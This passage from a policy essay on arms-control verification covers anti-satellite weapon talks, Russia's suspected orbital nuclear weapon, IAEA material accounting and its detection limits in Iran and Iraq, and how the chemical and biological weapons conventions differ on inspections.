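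Vaynman and Volpe count two later failures, in 1981–82 and 1987–89, but the evidence from these is weaker. The Soviet Union submitted draft treaties to the United Nations in 1981 and 1983, and the Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either. Secretary of State George Shultz cited verification as the reason for rejecting Soviet proposals. The Shuttle was still an obstacle, because the 1983 draft would have banned any military use of crewed spacecraft and the Shuttle launched the satellites the United States used to check compliance with arms agreements.

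In a March 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. A country that regularly docked spacecraft, as the Soviet Union did, could use this as cover to develop a spacecraft that would explode beside another country's satellite. Inspections might help reveal such a weapon, but inspectors might also learn far too much, because American satellites by then served so many military and civilian purposes, a condition that Vaynman and Volpe call high integration.

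In his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan named two further obstacles. Threats to American satellites came from many sources, and Soviet satellites that helped to find targets were also a danger. The second obstacle had nothing to do with checking compliance, and it gave the United States a reason to want a weapon that could destroy those satellites. In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*, Reagan (1987) said he was personally committed to making such a weapon operational. The failure of 1987–89 is therefore hard to blame on distinctiveness alone, even though the superpowers were accepting intrusive inspections of their missiles in the same period.

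The administration's argument also concerned a comprehensive ban. The Aerospace Corporation (2024) questions many American policymakers' belief that space agreements are impossible to verify, and treats verifiability as depending on the treaty's terms and the trust between the parties as well as on technology. A narrower ban on blowing up satellites in tests, for instance, would not require anyone to determine the Shuttle's purpose.

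### Russia's suspected nuclear satellite

The overlap between useful and hostile spacecraft has grown since then. In 2018 a British mission, RemoveDEBRIS, tested a net and a small harpoon for catching space junk. A craft that can drag down junk can also drag down a working satellite, as CEPA's *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity's Future in Outer Space* points out.

The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also under strain. In February 2024, the White House announced that Russia was developing, but had not yet deployed, an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. That April, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members had voted for it, according to CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024).

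American officials suspected that Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 km up, was testing parts for a nuclear weapon. Russia has said that the satellite is for surveillance and remote sensing, and has also claimed a scientific purpose. Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, told a CSIS audience in May 2024 that no other spacecraft used that region. Her argument relied on the deployment pattern, the kind of clue that analysts had used in the 1960s.

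The dispute became more urgent in November 2026. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) described a US Defense Intelligence Agency report on the threat. Days later, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, "Sputnik-S", within weeks. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and German officials would not confirm them (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear weapons, said he saw no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear into orbit (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

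In 1966 American officials could dismiss a single orbital bomb because they judged it by its effect on the balance of nuclear forces. Today more than 13,000 satellites operate in low Earth orbit, and one nuclear explosion might disable thousands of them. The treaty's lack of a verification system therefore matters more now than when the two sides signed it.

Tracking can't fill the gap because it identifies objects but not what they carry, as experts noted at a May 2026 meeting in Geneva (GCSP, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*, 2026). Several of them thought, however, that instruments could tell a warhead from a legitimate nuclear power source in orbit, given the right distance and enough resolution.

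Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, has designed one such instrument for an orbit like that of Cosmos 2553. The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons at that height, and they constantly strike any satellite there. When one hits a heavy metal, such as the uranium casing of a thermonuclear warhead, it knocks out neutrons. The number of neutrons per proton in a thick block of uranium is roughly

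Y = 50(E − 0.12)

where E is the proton's energy in billions of electronvolts. A proton with an energy of 1 on this scale would release about 44 neutrons. The detector would work out which direction each neutron came from, so as to ignore those rising from the Earth's atmosphere. In Danagoulian's calculations, a small inspecting satellite 4 km away could identify a warhead in about a week.

This kind of inspection is still only a concept, and the inspecting satellite would itself be hard to tell from a weapon. In May 2024 the United States described a new Russian satellite as "likely a counterspace weapon". Michigan Public (2024) reported that it had entered an orbit from which it could follow an American spy satellite. The Geneva experts warned that inspecting a satellite without its owner's cooperation could lead to escalation, although some thought that announcing the inspection publicly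 might reduce the risk. Without an announcement, the owner would not know why a foreign spacecraft was staying close to its satellite for a week.

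## Physical footprint: accounting for nuclear material

A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or the core of a bomb, and an outsider can't tell which by looking at the building. In 1967 a senior American official said that intelligence could often locate another country's nuclear plants, but that their activities were "usually impossible to determine without inspection". Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed over a similar difficulty. Yet nuclear technology has the most developed inspection system of any. The IAEA applied it in 190 states in 2024, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* in Nuclear Engineering International.

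The legal basis for accounting for nuclear material is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can confirm, through checks called safeguards, that the material is used peacefully. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) volunteer only some of their facilities for safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but accept safeguards on particular plants and materials. Panda and McKeon distinguish safeguards from arms control between rivals, since safeguards aim to establish that a country's civilian programme really is civilian. States tolerated inspections partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about their armed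 forces.

### Counting the material instead of finding the bomb

Satellites can't find a hidden warhead, but every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both must be manufactured. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3% and 5% for a power station and to about 90% for a weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant must then dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium. Both routes have traditionally needed large buildings, unusual equipment, trained staff and years of work.

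Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore chokepoints, stages of production that so few suppliers can perform that outsiders can watch or control them. If inspectors can account for all of a country's plutonium and enriched uranium, the country has no bomb, even in buildings they have never entered. Advanced AI chips are an input comparable to these materials because few companies can make them.

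This inference works only if the input has no substitute, which physics guarantees for nuclear weapons. Inspectors must also know of every place that produces the material and measure it well enough to notice a bomb's worth missing, and both have proved difficult.

### How safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and describes how each plant is laid out and how material flows through it. Inspectors use these descriptions to decide where to measure. A state must now report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, whereas the original rule normally required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The basic agreement does not cover mines or ore processing. Full safeguards begin when the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

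The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Staff measure what enters and leaves, and usually once a year they measure everything still in the plant. The books should then balance:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If measurements were perfect, any positive MUF would mean that material had gone missing. But CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, explains that measurement errors can make it appear in some years that more material left a plant than entered it.

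Inspectors seal containers and install cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements between visits.

Inspectors compare the operator's records with what is in the plant by counting items, taking samples and measuring radiation. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might try to deceive them, such as replacing real fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave, or exaggerating how much went out as waste.

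Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of individual uranium particles. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel suggests undeclared work. Environmental sampling can therefore reveal some of what the building does not show about how a plant is used, but the results still need interpretation. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant, and Iran said that they had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The IAEA later concluded that the evidence mostly supported this explanation.

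### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other states to respond. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235).

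How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the standard detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
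| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA may allow more time in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

The conversion times are cautious, because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Even so, a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month deadline. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* makes a case for cutting the quantities to about an eighth of their current size, which would be 1 kg for plutonium.

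### Measurement error in a large plant

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the scale of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and its measurements have an error of 1%. The error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state that took enough for one bomb would remove only 0.1% of the year's plutonium.

Inspectors must decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, they have to ignore anything below about 132 kg to keep false alarms down to 5%. A real loss would then have to be twice that size to give them a 95% chance of noticing it. The general formula is

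E = 3.29σA

where E is the smallest loss they can expect to detect, σ is the relative error and A is the amount handled between one full stocktaking and the next. For this plant, E is about 263 kg. Lyman cites a calculation for Rokkasho by the physicist Marvin Miller, who arrived at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

With the alarm set at this level, a state that diverted 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. Monthly stocktaking would reduce E to 22 kg, but this is still nearly three significant quantities, and the operator would have to interrupt production 12 times a year. The plant would need to cut its error to 0.03% to detect a loss of 8 kg with annual stocktaking.

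Actual plants have had discrepancies on this scale. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Powder had stuck to the equipment, but the instruments for measuring it were too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator first refused to cut open its equipment, then agreed after a campaign group publicised the discrepancy. It spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the missing amount was below 10 kg.

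At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe but stayed inside the plant, and nobody stole any of it. The first warning came from the plant's nuclear material accounts in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. The goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month.

Seals and cameras must therefore make up for the limits of the accounts, a point that CNIC reports the Japanese government makes in defence of its own plants. A camera that films a container leaving by the wrong door provides the same evidence whether the plant handles 80 kg a year or 8,000. But a camera does not measure how much plutonium is in the container, and both seals and cameras depend on an unbroken record, which inspectors call "continuity of knowledge". After a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again, with the errors that involves. For these reasons, Lyman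 urges the IAEA to improve its accounting rather than rely on other methods.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuge halls

Even good accounts cover only the plants inspectors know about. Early enrichment plants were hard to hide. Most used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through porous barriers that let lighter molecules through slightly more often. Each barrier separates so little that the gas must pass through thousands of stages. The K-25 building in Tennessee, which the United States built during the Second World War, was half a mile (800 metres) long and covered about 18 hectares.

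A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning a uranium gas in a cylinder at high speed, which throws the heavier molecules outwards. Each machine achieves far more separation than a diffusion stage, so a plant needs fewer stages and much less pumping. Diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each standard unit of enrichment work, while modern centrifuges use about 50. The diffusion plant at Tricastin in France used the output of up to three nuclear reactors. The centrifuge plant that replaced it needs about a fiftieth as much electricity for the same work.

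Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. Spread over a year, this would need an average of 1,400 kilowatts by diffusion but only about 30 by centrifuge, roughly as much as two dozen American homes use. A thousand centrifuges of a fairly early design could do this work in a hall of about 600 square metres, the size of a small warehouse. K-25, a diffusion plant, had about 300 times that area. It could also produce far more, so the electricity figures are the fairer comparison, but nobody could have made a diffusion plant as small as the centrifuge hall.

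Analysts could find a diffusion plant in satellite images by its size, power lines and cooling equipment, and estimate its output from its electricity supply. A centrifuge hall lacks such obvious signs and can be built underground. The public learned of Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2002, when an exiled opposition group named the site. In 2009 American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, at Fordow, designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in tunnels under a mountain.

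As enrichment plants became easier to hide, controlling special parts such as high-strength rotors became more important. Supplier states restricted exports of these parts, but a black-market network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A state can also avoid export controls by making the parts itself, so inspectors need to see its workshops as well as its plants.

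### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. They found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

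The equipment included huge magnets for electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq's programme employed thousands of people and needed a lot of electricity, yet Western intelligence had failed to recognise its main enrichment site. Few analysts expected anyone to revive such an old method. A large footprint therefore reveals an activity only to observers who know what to look for.

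Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as a turning point for safeguards. Before then, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct by examining the material at declared sites. Afterwards they also checked whether the declaration was complete. In 1993 the IAEA began reforms that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it report on their uranium mines, their nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places in those states at short notice and take environmental samples there.

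In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state, declared or not, was in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol in force, after finding no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. Finding no sign of a hidden plant is weaker evidence than material accounts that balance, especially when the plant could be as small as a centrifuge hall. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure that every secret activity would be discovered.

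### What inspectors can no longer see in Iran

Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The deal also let inspectors into the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the protocol at €10.4 million a year.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran restricted inspectors' access in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. By May 2025 the IAEA admitted that it no longer had continuity of knowledge about the programme, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

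On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. Inspectors stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026. In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

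According to the IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency had recently managed to inspect only the Bushehr nuclear power station in Iran. It could no longer establish the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock, whether enrichment had stopped, or how many centrifuges the country had.

Just before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done, so a small centrifuge hall could do the rest. As a solid, the uranium compound would fill less than a bathtub, although its owner would have to divide it among containers for safety. Inspectors should normally check such material every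 month.

Satellites still provide some information. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. Diplomats believe the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels. In November, 17 months after Iran declared the plant, the IAEA still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

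Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium because political decisions and war cut off their access. Their instruments had worked well until then. Losing access is more serious with centrifuges because they have a small footprint. If Iran had relied on gaseous diffusion, inspectors could at least have used satellites to watch for a new plant and its power supply.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November 2026. Iran says it can't discuss resuming inspections while under threat of attack. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while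 it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026). A government that expects more air strikes has reason to worry that an accurate declaration of where its uranium is could also be used to choose targets.

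## What inspectors learn besides compliance: chemical and biological weapons

Iran's worry that an enemy could use its declarations to choose targets is an example of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one state that the other is complying, without endangering the inspected state, and that often no level of monitoring does both.

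A state may have good reason to keep inspectors out even if it has broken no rule. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections under a proposed disarmament treaty because they might show that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would lose faith in the promise if it saw how poorly equipped Britain was to keep it. Khrushchev had a similar worry about American inspectors in 1963.

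### Too little access or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, deterring secret cheating requires a minimum level of monitoring. If satellites and spies can reach that level, the two states do not need inspections. If not, the suspected state can raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors in. But what the inspectors see may also help the watching state in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, the watching state would gain more by exploiting this information than by keeping the deal. The suspected state expects this and refuses to open up that far. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the suspected state will allow.

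Suppose, for example, that the suspected state will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 60%, and satellites alone provide 30%. The watching state values the deal at 100 points and an attack at 70. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Inspections can raise the chance of detection, but they also make an attack more valuable. Each ten percentage points of added detection raises the value of an attack by 5 points if the inspected plants are separate from other military secrets, and by 15 if they are among them.

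| Chance of detection | Value of attacking, few secrets nearby | Value of attacking, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no inspections) | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 80 | 100 |
| 60% | 85 | 115 |
| 90% | 100 | 160 |

When there are few secrets nearby, a deal is possible at any chance of detection from 60% to 90%. When there are many, the suspected state cannot safely allow a chance of detection above 50%, which is too low to deter cheating, so there is no deal. If satellites alone had provided a 60% chance, the secrets would not have mattered because inspectors would have been unnecessary.

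In the model, two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however much one of them stood to gain by cheating. With enough access, the inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. Both would save money while the deal lasted. This assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is more plausible for a missile factory than for a weapon whose production can start from a test tube.

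Coe and Vaynman's main recent case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government mostly obstructed inspectors' visits to his palaces and to the office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded him. Meanwhile, the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and the United States tried to have him overthrown. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states know how dangerous openness would be, but the United States largely failed to see the danger to Saddam.

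Negotiators can sometimes make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the missiles that the INF Treaty later banned. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies. They then proposed inspecting only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of permitted ones. Some researchers hope to design similarly limited inspections for AI.

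Soviet leaders also changed their view of the risk. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals' objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. A sceptic could reply that Soviet leaders first decided they wanted a treaty and then found its risks acceptable. If so, the trade-off became milder partly because of politics.

International inspectors could also, in principle, limit what other states learn by reporting only whether the inspected state is complying. But that state has to trust the inspectors, and in the 1960s West Germany suspected that some of them might be Soviet spies.

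### What integration adds to the risk

Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspection of it may reveal. Vaynman and Volpe, who introduced the term in this sense, grade military and civilian integration separately.

Inspections expose more secrets when a technology is widely used, for two reasons. Weapons may share parts or designs, so an inspector who examines one type of drone may learn the weak points of others. The equipment is also found in many places, often near other things a government wants to hide. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets and show a rival how many military drones the country could build in a war.

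Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology is both highly integrated and hard to distinguish from its permitted uses, a combination they call the "dead zone". Governments then need intrusive inspections to tell what others are doing but find them too risky to allow. In their view, anti-satellite weapons had entered the dead zone by the time the superpowers discussed limiting them.

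Military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but few other parts of an army or an economy depend on the technology. This helps to explain why West Germany could accept inspectors. In 1967, during negotiations over the NPT's inspection rules, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. In private talks with the United States, they raised no security worry beyond the civilian nuclear programme. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb.

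Low integration keeps inspections from exposing a state's other forces, but inspections can still reveal information that helps an enemy attack the inspected plants. How dangerous that is depends on how likely an attack is. West Germany had American protection and little reason to expect an air raid on its reactors, while Iran's enemies have already bombed its nuclear sites.

### Two weapons that hide in civilian industry

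Chemical and biological weapons are a useful test of these ideas because a state can hide either kind inside a civilian industry. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, are both colourless, odourless liquids, and a chemical plant may look the same from outside whichever it makes. Equipment that produces medicines can also grow germs for weapons, and a laboratory studying a disease uses many of the same methods as one preparing to spread it.

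The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Armies have kept both in special units, apart from most of their other forces, but the industries behind them supply much of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe therefore give modern chemical and biological technology the same ratings of low distinctiveness, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet chemical weapons are subject to one of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control, while the treaty on biological weapons has no inspections.

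### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union agreed to them in 1987, the year it signed the INF Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and only North Korea, Egypt, Israel and South Sudan are not parties to it.

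The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable type and quantity. The Biological Weapons Convention follows the same principle, known as the general purpose criterion. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by CBW Events, a service that reports on the biological treaty's meetings, points out that this principle lets a ban cover agents nobody has yet discovered. But the principle makes violations harder to recognise than under the INF Treaty's total ban, because an inspector who finds a tank of chlorine has to find out what it is for.

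To make the task manageable, the convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules.

| List | What it covers | Example | Limit or reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their closest ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Sarin | A state may hold no more than one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with modest civilian uses that a state could divert to weapons | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Reporting starts at 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
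| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Reporting starts above 30 tonnes a year |

Vaynman and Volpe give chlorine as an example of a Schedule 3 chemical, but it is not on any of the schedules. Only the general purpose criterion covers it.

Each member declares its weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set thresholds. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the weapons being destroyed. They also routinely visit civilian plants to check that the equipment, records and chemicals match the declaration.

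A challenge inspection is for suspicions that a routine visit can't settle. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state, including an undeclared one. The host gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it.

Such sweeping access worried governments with secret military sites and companies with trade secrets. The negotiators responded with managed access, which lets the host lock papers and equipment in safes or cover sensitive machinery. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. In the numerical example, this would be like reducing the loss from each step in detection from 15 points towards 5. But inspectors can't see through a cover, so managed access may also lower the chance of detection.

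Vaynman and Volpe find that armed forces saw benefits and few risks in the inspections. Chemical companies were more reluctant, but governments in many countries already inspected their plants for safety and pollution. By the 1990s the technology was also mature, and a visitor would have found few secrets worth stealing. The companies came to accept inspections and helped write procedures that protected their commercial information.

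In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia and the United States had owned more than 90% of it. This is a remarkable result, although declared stockpiles are the easiest to check because their owners show inspectors where they are. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was not on any schedule at the time, and the attack needed only a tiny amount.

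### Syria and the unused challenge inspection

Syria was the convention's hardest test. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. While its civil war continued, it handed them over for destruction abroad, finishing by June 2014.

But Syria had not given up everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had also dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. For years its experts reported gaps in Syria's declaration that they could not resolve. President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors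 in. The OPCW then said there might be more than 100 sites connected with the old programme, many more than Assad had declared.

As in Iraq before 1991, inspectors in Syria could not tell whether the government had declared everything. It could not easily have hidden 1,300 tonnes of chemicals while inspectors were asking for them, but a smaller stock was easier to hide, and a few tonnes were enough for later attacks.

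No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Members dealt with Syria through fact-finding missions and repeated questions about its declaration. A request carries risks for the government that makes it. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. Coe and Vaynman also cite research on how revealing evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect, for instance by exposing a spy. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but after almost 30 years without one, a cheating state might reasonably discount it.

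### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The negotiators left out inspections on purpose. According to a history that Vaynman and Volpe quote, on-site inspection would have been "unacceptably intrusive to the Soviet Union". They also recognised that inspections would have had to be very intrusive because of biology's growing role in science and industry. The United States did not press for inspections. It saw little military use for biological weapons, had already decided to end its own programme and assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would hold with hardly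 any monitoring when the temptation to cheat is this weak.

The assumption was wrong. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

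Vaynman and Volpe suggest that having no treaty might have been better than having one with such compliance problems. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is more favourable, noting that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared and giving the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. But the record also fits another explanation, which is that states stayed away from these weapons because they are hard to control and of doubtful use in battle.

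### The inspection protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement meant to fill the gap. By 2001 they had a draft under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because legal and illegal work looked so similar. They also said visitors might learn secrets about American defences against biological weapons and confidential information from companies. These objections, that inspections would reveal too little about compliance and too much about other matters, match the two limits in Coe and Vaynman's model. The talks needed consensus, so the American refusal ended them.

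American biotechnology companies had more to protect than chemical companies did. Their research was moving quickly, and a competitor could benefit from a glimpse of an unpatented process. Vaynman and Volpe report that the industry actively opposed inspections. The European Union supported the protocol, even though several of its members also had large pharmaceutical industries. European and American governments were judging the same technology and the same draft, so at least part of their disagreement was political.

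### The working group in 2026

Instead of inspections, members of the convention submit yearly reports on subjects such as laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. By December 2025 they had submitted 117 reports for the year, the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events (2025). The convention has nearly 190 members, and nobody systematically checks the reports.

Members returned to the question of verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which works by consensus, was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that it closed its December session that year without a final report. In February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that the convention's next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification.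 The United States wanted that group to concentrate on the bans themselves and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted a broader scope.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all the passages on what verification talks might cover. None of this is binding until they accept the whole document. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

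UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026. Some of the hardest remaining questions are about matters other than inspection, such as trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute in which some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Even if delegates settle everything in December, they will have agreed to more talks about verification but not to any inspections.

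### How much of the difference is physical

Some of the difference between the two treaties comes from the weapons themselves. Armies have needed tonnes of chemical agents, so they have also needed bunkers, filling plants and large supplies of ingredients. Biological agents can do far more damage per kilogram. In 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 1,000 kg of sarin released over Washington on a clear, calm night would kill 3,000 to 8,000 people, and that 100 kg of anthrax spores would kill one to three million.

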